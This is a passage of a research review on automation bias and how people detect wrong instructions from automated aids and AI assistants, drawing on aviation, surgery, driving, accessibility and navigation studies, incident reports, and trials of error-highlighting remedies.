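Shutting down an engine is a physical act, but it gives the pilot much less information than turning a child-proof cap does. The controls respond normally and the engine stops, whether or not there is a fire. The only evidence against the message was that the other indicators showed nothing unusual, so to catch the error a pilot had to look for signs of fire and notice that they were missing.

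Some pilots later recalled several indicators that had confirmed the fire, and used them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can work against pilots because they tend to see what they expect to see.

It is unclear when the false memories formed. Pilots may have misread the instruments during the flight and thought they had checked the message and found it correct, or they may have filled in the details later, perhaps without having checked at all. In either case, they would have told an interviewer that they had verified the fire. The same problem affects any experiment that relies on people's own accounts of what they checked.

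The researchers also made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. That may only be because careful pilots also feel more accountable.

Every pilot in the experiment had the alerting system, so the experiment cannot show how many would have shut down the engine without it. A separate study mentioned in Aviation Today offers a rough comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition.

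Pilots sometimes notice when instruments conflict. In a later experiment that Mosier describes, pilots who received contradictory information checked more and took longer to reach a diagnosis. When the researchers put them under time pressure, as a fire warning does, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

### Students with perfect gauges and an imperfect aid

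Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) added the comparison group that the pilot experiment lacked. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

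The session had eight flights, lasting a little over an hour in total, and 100 events. The aid gave the right directive for 88 events, gave no message about six, and gave a wrong directive for the other six.

| | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Misses among the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
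| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. The 3% figure also makes the unaided students look more accurate than they were. For the six unannounced events, the researchers counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button. For the other 88, they counted only the right response, and unaided students failed to give it 18% of the time. The lenient rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain why students with the aid missed so many more events.

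Contrary evidence was easier to find here than in Rejc's headset study, because the students needed only to glance at a gauge on the same screen, while Rejc's participants had to compare the assistant's instruction with a page of text. Later laboratory work on automated diagnosis has found three reasons why people follow a wrong directive in such conditions: they don't check fully, they see the contradiction and discount it, or they look at the evidence without taking it in. Skitka and colleagues recorded button presses, so their data can't be used to tell which of these happened.

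The students followed most of the aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy. They estimated afterwards that about 82% of its directives had been correct, when the true figure was 94%. One reason they followed the wrong ones may be that a wrong button press carried no penalty, whereas looking away from the target could spoil their tracking.

Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although the report's summary describes the relationship the other way round. As with the trust ratings in the headset study, the students gave these estimates after the errors, so either could have caused the other.

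Students differed widely. Of the 39 whose results the report gives, nine followed all six wrong directives and ten followed two or fewer. If every student had had the same independent 65% chance of following each directive, we would expect about three to follow all six and about four to follow two or fewer. The headset study showed a similar spread. An average can therefore hide large differences between users, some of whom catch nearly every wrong instruction while others catch almost none.

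In another experiment in the same report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. They followed an average of 3.25 wrong directives out of six, and working in pairs made no significant difference. The partner had to solve a set of multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, and co-pilots are often similarly busy.

### Descriptions and commands

The students' aid told them which button to press. An aid can instead describe the situation and leave the choice of action to the user. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two kinds of aid with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond.

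Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots handled the ice worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Flying through ice requires continuous control of an aircraft that responds, unlike pressing a button in Skitka's experiment. The aircraft's response evidently did not stop wrong advice from doing harm, perhaps because pilots cannot tell whether the ice or their own reaction is making the aircraft handle badly.

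A description may be safer than an instruction because the pilot can check it against what the aircraft is doing and still has to work out how to act. Similarly, a household assistant could say "this cap is child-proof" instead of "turn the cap". But each group had only nine pilots, so the size of any advantage is uncertain.

### Correct guidance that hides a problem

Even correct guidance can stop a professional from noticing something. Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons Blinded by Enhanced Navigation*, asked 32 surgeons and trainees to guide an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target inside a cadaver. Fifteen saw anatomical outlines drawn over the camera picture, and the other 17 saw the ordinary picture. The researchers had placed a serious surgical complication and a loose screw near the target without mentioning either.

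| | With outlines | Ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the complication | 0 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Noticed the screw | 1 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Noticed at least one | 1 of 15 (7%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Median distance from the target | 2.1 mm | 4.1 mm |

The outlines helped people get about twice as close to the target, but they also seem to have taken up nearly all of their users' attention. The two objects were in plain view in the same picture as the outlines, so nobody had to look away from the guidance to see them.

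The outlines were accurate, so the experiment did not test whether surgeons follow wrong guidance. But an outline a few millimetres out of place would be hard to catch for the same reason, since the surgeon would have to notice that it didn't match the tissue beneath it. Five of the 17 people with the ordinary picture also missed both objects, so concentrating on a delicate manual task may cause some misses even without guidance.

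### Supervising a machine that acts

The pilots and students had to act before a wrong instruction could take effect, whereas someone supervising a machine has to step in to keep it from carrying out an error. Hesitating over a wrong instruction on a headset therefore prevents the mistake for the moment, but a driver who hesitates while an automated car heads for an obstacle will hit it.

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied this kind of hesitation on a test track. Drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers were also told explicitly what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 (28%) crashed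 while looking at the object. With that sample, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

These drivers saw the obstacle and could have steered, so neither poor visibility nor busy hands can explain the crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, they may have expected it to brake or swerve, and waited until it was too late.

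The result differs sharply from that of the simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, where drivers knew to expect the automation to miss obstacles and steered around nearly all the ones it missed. A general warning that a system has limits may help people much less than knowing that it is about to fail, although the two experiments also used different vehicles, obstacles and kinds of automation.

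Muscle stimulation partly resembles both situations. The user can refuse it beforehand, as with a spoken instruction, but once the current flows, a user who is merely puzzled will let the movement finish, as several did in the study by Ho and colleagues. A user holding a blade would then be in the same position as the drivers on the track.

### Wrong advice on a screen

People judging on-screen advice get no physical sign that it is wrong, so their behaviour might indicate what physical feedback adds. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 46 online workers answered difficult questions, including reading comprehension, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. The researchers picked the questions on which an AI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. Each worker saw the model's two most likely answers, with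 a short explanation of each, and could look things up online. Workers adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's main answer was right and 61% when it was wrong.

The 61% overstates how often people accepted a wrong answer. When the model was wrong, workers who adopted a suggestion still answered correctly 22% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes right. Workers therefore adopted a suggestion and answered incorrectly in about 48% of the cases where the model was wrong (0.61 × 0.78).

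The wrong suggestions did not clearly make people less accurate either. On the questions that the model got wrong, workers who saw its suggestions were correct 25% of the time, compared with 19% for those without any help, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people who adopted a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway. Xu and colleagues still describe the pattern as overreliance, because the suggestions helped significantly only when the model was right.

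*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each judged 16 cars from photographs and specifications, with advice from a model that the researchers had arranged to be right 75% of the time. People who saw only the model's overall verdict overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, all with explanations, overrode 35.4%.

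With only two possible answers, someone who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would override it half the time. These participants rejected wrong advice less often than that, but they also rejected correct advice less often, in 32% of cases with the plain display and 23% with the detailed one. The detailed display mostly made people more inclined to agree. Participants' sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 4.9 for the students who felt a motorised brace reverse their arm.

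Overriding the advice also did more harm than good. Across all four versions of the display, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They reached the right verdict between 62% and 67% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice. A low override rate is a poor measure of bad judgement when people have little ability to tell good advice from bad.

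In some on-screen experiments, the AI is usually wrong, so its accuracy can't justify following it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a study by Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi, who asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose a model that usually got these questions wrong. Without AI, people said "I don't know" 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With it, these fell to 3% and 9%, while average confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16%.

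If the accuracy figures cover all questions, including those people declined to answer, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Most of that increase came from people who would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. In a physical task, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to stop and look for help. An assistant that always offers a next step could discourage people from stopping, though nobody in this study had a physical object to check the answer against.

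### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

People adopted 61% of the suggestions shown on a screen and recovered from an error in 90% of muscle-stimulation trials, but the experiments differ too much to conclude from these figures that using the body makes errors easier to catch.

| Experiment | Share of instructions that were wrong | What people could check | Result when the instruction was wrong |
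|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students with an aid | 6% | Gauges and a map on the same screen | Followed 65% |
| Rejc, juice mixer | 19% (first task) | A correct manual beside the instruction | Followed 39% |
| Ho and colleagues, muscle stimulation | 83% of first attempts | The object in their hands | Recovered in 90% of trials |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 25% | Photographs and specifications | Agreed with 56% to 65% |
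| Xu and colleagues, hard questions | 62% of the questions analysed | Anything they could find online | Adopted a suggestion in 61% of cases |

The tasks differ most in difficulty. Nearly everyone can judge whether a bottle is open, but few people can judge an answer to a question chosen because it is hard for an advanced AI model. Expertise therefore means something different in each row. The car buyers had relevant experience but could not test a price, while someone who had never used a child-proof cap could test one in a second.

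It is unclear how the frequency of errors affects whether people notice them. Frequent errors probably made participants in the muscle-stimulation study more wary, but the online workers also saw many wrong answers and still adopted most of them. The workers got no feedback on which answers were wrong, so they had little chance to learn.

How the studies scored people may matter as much as these other factors. An on-screen study ends once it has recorded the person's answer, whereas Ho and colleagues let people look at the result and ask again. If the online workers had learned that an answer was wrong and could have tried another, many would have corrected their mistakes too.

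Skitka's students used their hands but got almost no feedback from doing so, because a button feels the same whether or not it is the right one to press. They followed wrong directives about as often as people agreed with wrong on-screen advice. The similarity could be a coincidence, given the differences in the table. But we would also expect it if people catch errors from what happens to the object they are handling, and moving their hands makes little difference by itself.

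## Observation and incident reports from everyday use

Blind people who assemble furniture or set up appliances with AI tools can handle the object, but many of the results can be seen but not felt. In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied how blind people manage these tasks, first through interviews and then by watching people work.

### Assembling products without sight

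In one study, 15 blind adults described a product they had recently assembled, one they had learned to use and one they had tried to fix. Most trusted the printed manual above anything else. To read it, they photographed the pages with apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI, which describe pictures aloud, or asked ChatGPT questions. They estimated that they finished such tasks without human help only about 10% of the time.

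Seven other blind people then worked with four real products and the manufacturers' manuals. They had four times as long as sighted members of the research team had needed. They could use their usual AI tools but not videos or volunteers, and an experimenter helped only when asked. After they had set the timer and the alarm clock, the experimenter secretly introduced a fault for them to find.

| Task | People who finished in time without help | Steps completed correctly without help |
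|---|---|---|
| Assemble part of a desk organiser | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| Assemble a ring light | 1 of 7 | 48% |
| Set a lamp timer | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| Find the fault in the timer | 0 of 7 | 0% |
| Set an alarm clock | 0 of 7 | 0% |
| Find the fault in the alarm clock | 0 of 7 | 0% |

The scoring counted every step after a wrong one as wrong, so the low percentages don't mean that people did nearly every step incorrectly. The study also had no comparison group using, say, a braille manual, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the AI tools and how much from manuals that rely on diagrams.

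The one success came from a former carpenter, who also completed three of the four steps on the desk organiser. He did no better than the others on the timer and the clock. This fits the prediction that people who know a task can correct poor instructions, though the evidence comes from only one person.

### What asking again achieved

Participants spent 20–30% of their time on re-prompting. Writing the questions and waiting for replies took less than 2%, so they presumably spent most of the re-prompting time listening to answers and trying to apply them. They also replayed each step 8 to 10 times, because the tools combined several actions into one long instruction.

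Asking again seldom helped. Even when participants said that they were blind and wanted something they could feel, about 80% of answers still relied on colours, printed labels or figures. Sending a photograph of the product often made the answers worse, because they described the picture instead of addressing the question. By contrast, in the muscle-stimulation study by Ho and colleagues, anyone who asked again received a correct sequence.

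Padma Reddy and colleagues judged that 64% of all the answers contained confident false statements. How participants fared depended on what was false:

| Error in the answer | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| It dealt with the wrong step | A question about panels A and D brought instructions for panel F | Participants usually noticed, and recovered by re-prompting |
| It mentioned a part that did not exist | An AM/PM slider on the alarm clock | Participants searched in vain and needed more help |
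| It misdescribed how something worked | A click that never came | Participants searched in vain and needed more help |
| It gave a wrong detail or order | Setting the on and off times before the current time | Participants often got stuck until someone had corrected several steps |

Users can easily catch an answer about the wrong panel because they can compare it with the question they have just asked. An instruction that mentions a nonexistent slider is much harder to catch, because someone who runs their fingers over a clock and finds no slider may think they simply missed it. One interviewee who had searched for a button that did not exist said that "you start doubting yourself instead of the instructions".

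Some people also discovered mistakes late. One interviewee built a utility cart whose parts seemed to fit, became suspicious as the work went on, and called a sighted volunteer, who said it was wrong. The interviewee had to start again. Another could not get a printer to work because she had left a strip of protective tape in place. Both the manual and the app had mentioned the tape, but in the middle of a long instruction. Nine of the 15 interviewees had given up on tasks with steps bundled together like this and turned to a sighted person.

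They wanted instructions that let them confirm each step, for example by telling them to feel for a click and what to do if there wasn't one. When participants in the second study asked the experimenter for help, they received instructions like this and needed nearly 80% fewer clarifications than with the AI tools. But the experimenter also knew the right answer, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

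The study took place in June and July 2025, mostly with an app that ran on GPT-4. Newer models may make fewer or different errors. The study counted wrong answers, but not how many of them people noticed.

### Checking by touch, by a second tool or by asking someone

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how many errors people noticed. Twelve blind and low-vision people at home picked up 15 grocery items, photographed each with a phone app, heard the name the app gave it and judged whether the name was right. They went through the items twice, and the app was right about 76% of the time.

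Participants caught 49% of the wrong names on average and rejected about 4% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8, which is higher than the very low figure for people judging car prices on a screen and lower than the near-perfect one for students who felt a brace reverse their arm. Touch helped when objects differed in shape, weight or texture, but was little use for telling a can of Coca-Cola from a can of Diet Coke, and the researchers had deliberately included such pairs. Participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, so they were probably more alert than they would be in a shop. In a second round with the same items, they were faster but no better at spotting errors.

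Many people don't check what their recognition apps tell them. Hong and Kacorri asked participants about each recognition app they used regularly and got 20 answers. In nine of them, the person never verified what the app reported. Some found the mistakes obvious, but one said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modelling by blind designers, states the problem more strongly, saying that blind users cannot independently confirm AI-generated visual content. That may be true of a model on a screen, but people have ways to check a physical object. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people and collected many examples:

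- An app identified a package as a possible ice pop. The user felt the cellophane and the shape and knew that it was corn on the cob.
- A man or woman looking for a lavender shirt heard that it was light blue, and went by the feel of the material instead.
- A teacher asked an app to read the extension number of an office phone, then dialled it to check and reached the school counsellor.
- A teacher doubted an app's report of a vending machine in the staff room, and asked a colleague. The machine was there.

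The last case was a false alarm that a quick question cleared up. The phone call shows how someone can check a visual fact by ear with almost no effort. The call also happened before anyone needed the number in an emergency.

A second app is a weaker check. When one person photographed a room with two apps, one app reported a clock where the other reported a hat. The disagreement showed that at least one app was wrong, but not which. Agreement can also mislead if both apps run on the same model or receive the same blurred photograph. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) notes that people also retake the picture from another angle, which at least gives the model a different image. In *Lost in Instructions*, only two of the 15 interviewees routinely compared apps before acting, and some people gave up when the answers kept conflicting.

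Asking a sighted person is usually the most reliable check, and people tend to save it for things that matter. Many of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed first tried an app on things they already knew, to learn where it fails. This test works best for errors that are easy to recognise.

The most serious errors may be the hardest to notice. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 experienced blind and low-vision users kept a diary for two weeks while using an app based on GPT-4o. The app's first description of a photograph was nearly always accurate, averaging 2.9 out of 3. But 22% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, and 35% of those about text and graphics contained errors. Some gave a medicine as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, or the wrong cooking time, which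 a person can't detect by touching the pill or the oven.

Users rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Good descriptions may have encouraged them to trust the less reliable answers that followed, which would be what Lee and See call low specificity. The diary study did not test this, and a general trust rating cannot show which answers users believed.

People can sometimes expose an AI's false claim by testing it with a movement. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) describes a blind participant who asked ChatGPT to speak up when a spice bottle's label came into view. ChatGPT agreed but stayed silent as the participant turned the bottle all the way round. The participant noticed the failure but wrongly concluded that ChatGPT couldn't read the label, when it actually gave descriptions only in reply to questions. Another participant worked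 out this limitation, asked ChatGPT about it, received a false assurance, and disproved it by sweeping the camera around the room.

A third participant worked around this by asking "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times until the answer was yes. This was tedious, but it worked because each answer was about a new view of the room. The researchers found ChatGPT's directions mostly inaccurate. In one case, it told a person that there was a staircase behind them when there was none. The app displayed a warning against using it for navigation, but only briefly and in a form that screen readers could not detect.

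### Drivers who followed their navigation

Some drivers have followed GPS directions into lakes, onto railway lines and up motorway ramps, even though they could check the directions by looking at the road. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues made the first systematic study of such incidents. They asked police departments and safety agencies in the United States and Germany for records, but none kept a database. They therefore searched English-language news from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After they removed opinion pieces and duplicate reports, 158 separate incidents remained. Two researchers trained in geography and computing classified them.

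Crashes made up 90 of the incidents (57%). Another 31 left people stranded, 25 were long detours, seven involved driving on the wrong side of the road, and five involved trespassing. Fifty-two people died, but 21 of the fatal incidents involved distraction, as when a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The directions may have been correct in those cases, so the 52 deaths can't all be attributed to following wrong ones.

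Among cases where the researchers could identify a technical cause, the most common was missing or incorrect information about a road (64 cases, 53%). The road existed, but the system lacked correct information about its surface, its width or the height of a bridge over it. The resulting directions can be wrong for only some vehicles. A truck driver, for example, may receive a route that thousands of car drivers have followed safely.

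The researchers sorted cases by what went wrong with the technology, not by what the driver could have noticed, but individual cases differ greatly in this respect:

| What happened | What the driver could have noticed |
|---|---|
| A driver in Belgium heading for a nearby station ended up in Croatia | Road signs in several languages, and a journey far longer than expected |
| A driver went through a "Yield" sign and hit a cyclist because the screen showed "go straight" | The sign |
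| A driver turned right at night onto a railway track beside a motorway ramp, and a train later destroyed the car | Rails instead of a road, but in the dark and with two possible right turns side by side |
| A driver told to take the first left at a roundabout entered a motorway exit at night and died | Very little before turning, then traffic coming the wrong way |
| A British family took an unsealed road in Australia and spent four days stranded after heavy rain | The surface, though they believed that the road was a shortcut |

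In the first two cases, plain evidence contradicted the directions. The family on the Australian road, like some participants in the muscle-stimulation study, had an explanation that made a strange direction seem reasonable. Stranding like theirs is hard to avoid because a muddy road usually gets worse gradually, and by the time a driver is certain it's the wrong one, the car may be unable to turn round.

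The driver on the railway track kept going for about ten kilometres. Lin and colleagues suggest that the navigation device may have contributed, because navigation software moves a car's displayed position to the nearest road on the map. A driver who checked the screen would have seen the car on the road.

Of the drivers whose home area was known, 78% were away from it. One who drove into a swamp explained that she didn't know the area and "just thought it was okay". Local knowledge probably helps people reject bad directions. But people also use navigation most where they don't know the way, so the 78% alone doesn't show that drivers away from home are worse at catching errors.

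Some mistakes begin with the user. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"* describes a couple bound for Denmark who entered Puttgarten, on the island of Rügen, instead of the ferry port of Puttgarden. Each turn was correct for the destination they had entered, so only the overall direction could have revealed the mistake.

A more recent death shows that a driver may have little warning that a route is wrong. In 2022 Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, after driving at night off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that his family had sued Google, alleging that its map had directed him across the bridge. State troopers had found no barriers or warning signs there. The lawsuit also alleges that another resident had noticed the error and reported it to Google in 2020. These are the family's allegations, not court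 findings.

### Acting on a chatbot's answer

It can be hard to establish what a chatbot told someone to do. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He went to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and later had hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre; the normal range is about 1 to 7 mg.

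The doctors never saw the man's conversation. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, and they thought the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, the reply included bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. So the man may have taken an answer that was correct for another purpose and applied it where it was dangerous.

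The man had warning signs, including fatigue, poor sleep and unsteadiness, but they built up slowly and could have had many causes. He noticed that something was poisoning him but blamed the wrong source. Bromide can also cause paranoia, which may have impaired the judgement he needed to trace his illness to the salt.

Less is certain about three hikers whom rescuers brought down from Mount Shasta in California at the end of August 2026. Williams (2026), in *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued*, describes them as novices who had planned the trip with Google's Gemini. Tangermann (2026), in *Hikers Rescued After Using Google AI to Plan Disastrous Trip*, reports that they were heading for the summit and became stranded near the Clear Creek route. ABC News (2026), in *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued*, quotes the sheriff's office calling the use of AI for planning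 a "critical misstep".

That judgement is about how the hikers prepared and doesn't identify a wrong instruction. Gemini might have given them a bad route or timetable, given them a reasonable plan they didn't follow, or answered a question that didn't mention their inexperience. Each would call for a different remedy. The hikers evidently knew they were in trouble by the time they needed rescue, but an investigator would need the conversation and a record of the conditions on the way up to say whether they could have known earlier.

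There are other reports like the Shasta rescue. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) describes chatbots as the latest technology to lead to wilderness rescues. But people also got lost with paper maps and bad advice from friends, and a list of rescues doesn't show whether chatbots have made wilderness trips more or less safe.

### Repairing failed exchanges at home

Most failures at home are less dramatic. For *Communication Breakdowns Between Families and Alexa*, Beneteau, Richards and colleagues (2019) placed an Amazon Echo Dot in ten families' homes for four weeks and analysed 59 exchanges that had broken down. Family members often repaired them together by repeating or rewording the request, changing how they pronounced it, or telling one another what to say. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018) recorded Echo use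 in five homes and likewise found that people used the device's reply to work out what to try next.

These families knew what they had asked for, so they could tell at once when the wrong song played. The studies are therefore good evidence about how people re-prompt a device, but poor evidence about whether they detect mistakes. They also suggest that a second person can help, although one did not in Skitka's flight simulator, possibly because everyone in a living room hears the mistake, while a co-pilot with other duties has to look for it.

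### Why incident reports give no detection rate

News reports and medical cases mostly record errors that people missed, or noticed too late, and that then did harm. A driver who sees a lake ahead and turns round has no reason to call a journalist. Neither does someone who follows a wrong direction and arrives five minutes late. The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = W × (1 − d) × h × r

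The number of incident reports depends on how many wrong instructions a system gives, the share that people catch in time, the share of missed errors that do harm, and the share of harmful cases that someone reports. Suppose that one navigation system gives 10,000 wrong directions and drivers catch 99% of them, while another gives 500 and drivers catch 80%. Drivers miss 100 wrong directions from each system. If a tenth of those do harm and half of the harmful cases are reported in the news, each system produces five reports, although drivers are twenty times as likely to miss a wrong direction from the second.

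The share that reaches the news also varies with the type of incident. Lin and colleagues warn that newspapers may favour fatal accidents, but also that some fatal accidents may be undercounted because a driver who dies alone may leave no evidence of what the device displayed. Survivors can describe what happened, but some have a reason to blame the device, such as the man police caught driving the wrong way along an Australian highway for more than 10 kilometres.

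Incident reports can show that a certain kind of error happens and which clues people had. To find out how often people catch errors, however, researchers need a record of every instruction, including the correct ones, and of how the person judged each one. Hong and Kacorri could calculate a rate because they had this information for every item that participants picked up. The diary study came close, since it kept the photographs, questions and answers. The researchers could have gone back to each wrong answer and asked whether the user had noticed the error.

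## Trials of ways to help people catch and correct errors

A remedy for wrong instructions can act before a person moves, while they are moving, or after something has gone wrong. The muscle-stimulation assistant that Ho and colleagues built has safeguards at all three points, but their user study tested only one of them properly:

| Safeguard | When it acts | What the user study showed about it |
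|---|---|---|
| A spoken summary of the movement, which the user has to confirm | Before | Nothing, because the researchers switched it off |
| A preview by weak movement, or by a tingle too faint to move the limb | Before | Nothing, because participants felt only full-strength movements |
| Saying "stop" or moving against the stimulation | During | Little, because no task tested whether a user could stop a harmful movement in time |
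| Saying "think again" | After, or as soon as something feels wrong | Most people recovered, but the new sequence was always correct |

Other researchers have tested remedies with walking directions, augmented reality instructions and on-screen advice. A good remedy helps people tell wrong instructions from right ones. One that only makes people more suspicious leads them to reject more right instructions as well as more wrong ones, and one that only makes them more obedient leads them to follow more of both.

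### Highlighting doubtful words

HEAR, a navigation system, highlights possible errors in its own directions and suggests corrections, whereas a general warning doesn't help people find the errors. Zhao, Khanh and Daumé III (2024), in *Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions by Highlighting Potential Errors*, tested HEAR with 80 online workers, who clicked through photographic copies of real homes.

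A language model wrote the directions from pictures taken along a route. In a sample of 40, about two-thirds contained at least one phrase that did not fit the route, such as a door on the wrong side. HEAR checks each instruction in three stages:

1. A detector receives the pictures of the route and the instruction, with one phrase marked. It estimates the chance that the phrase is wrong, and HEAR highlights up to three phrases that pass a set threshold.
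2. A second model estimates whether a doubtful phrase needs replacing, because the turn is to the left and not the right, or removing, because there is no turn at all.
3. HEAR scores the possible corrections and offers the best three if the user clicks on the highlight.

The scores combine the two models' estimates:

score of a replacement = chance that the phrase needs replacing × how well the new phrase fits the route

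score of a deletion = chance that the phrase needs removing

Suppose the second model gives "turn right" a 70% chance of needing replacement, and "turn left" fits the pictures with a score of 0.8. Then replacing the phrase with "turn left" scores 0.56 and deleting it scores 0.30, so "turn left" ranks first.

To train the detector, the researchers took directions written by people and added errors by swapping rooms, objects or turns, or by inserting a stray sentence, which produced about 165,000 pairs of right and wrong examples. The trained detector scored 66.5 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed errors against false highlights, compared with 43.8 for random guessing. The right correction was among its top three suggestions 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random picks.

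The University of Maryland's online demonstration shows likely errors in orange and has a "Check" button that reveals whether the user has reached the goal. In the experiment, five people tried each of 18 routes with each version of the system, for 90 attempts per version. An attempt succeeded if the person finished within three metres of the goal.

| What users saw | Successful attempts | Average distance from the goal | Average number of checks |
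|---|---|---|---|
| Only a general warning | 62 of 90 (69%) | 6.6 m | 2.9 |
| HEAR's highlights | 68 of 90 (76%) | 4.7 m | 3.4 |
| HEAR's highlights and suggestions | 70 of 90 (78%) | 4.6 m | 4.1 |
| Highlights by the researchers | 73 of 90 (81%) | 3.4 m | 3.5 |
| Highlights and corrections by the researchers | 79 of 90 (88%) | 2.7 m | 3.6 |

Zhao and colleagues report that HEAR increased success by 13% in relative terms, from 69% to 78%, or eight more successes in 90 attempts. It also cut the distance from the goal by 29%. Neither improvement was statistically significant. The improvements were significant only when the researchers had marked the errors themselves, which suggests that accurate highlights can help a good deal.

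Everyone in the experiment knew that the directions might be wrong, so HEAR probably did more than make people suspicious. But the researchers recorded where users ended up without analysing which phrases they rightly or wrongly rejected, so the results can't show whether users got better at judging the instructions.

HEAR's suggestions may have helped partly by making users more persistent. Users who had them checked their position 4.1 times per route, compared with 2.9 for those with only the general warning, and they checked more often even when they eventually failed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that someone with no clue to where the error lies may decide the whole instruction is useless and give up, whereas a highlight with three alternatives gives them a few places to try. Persistence can't be the whole explanation, though, because users with the researchers' corrections succeeded more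 often with fewer checks.

False highlights sometimes misled people. One correct instruction was to walk past a reception desk and out of the door on the right, but HEAR highlighted the part about the door and suggested deleting it. A user who saw only the highlight still reached the goal, but another who also saw the suggestion went the other way. The researchers think the false highlight and the wrong suggestion reinforced each other.

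Two features of this experiment would be hard to reproduce in a kitchen or workshop. Trying a wrong room in a virtual house takes only a few clicks, but a person can't drill a hole in three places to find the right one. The detector also had pictures of the correct route to compare with the words. An assistant that mistakes a child-proof cap for an ordinary one and leaves out the push has no such reference, so nothing would lead it to highlight "turn the cap".

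### Questions that make people think about a step

If people catch errors by knowing how a task works, an assistant could help by teaching them as they go. In *From Following to Understanding*, Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025) added short questions to augmented reality instructions for making pour-over coffee and assembling a circuit. Some questions challenged an assumption ("Is this step really necessary?"). Others were about how a step affected the outcome, or what would happen if the user did something differently, such as using light-roast beans.

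The researchers chose these prompts after nine people tried eleven kinds. Most of the nine disliked being told to pause and reflect, which one person called "a bit bossy". In the final version, a question that users could ignore appeared in small yellow text three seconds after the instruction.

Sixteen beginners then did one task with the questions and the other without. They scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on a quiz about the task when they had the questions, and they opened explanations of the instructions about two-thirds more often. About 15 of 16 attempts succeeded with the questions and 11 of 16 without, but this difference was not statistically significant. Most participants did not find the questions distracting.

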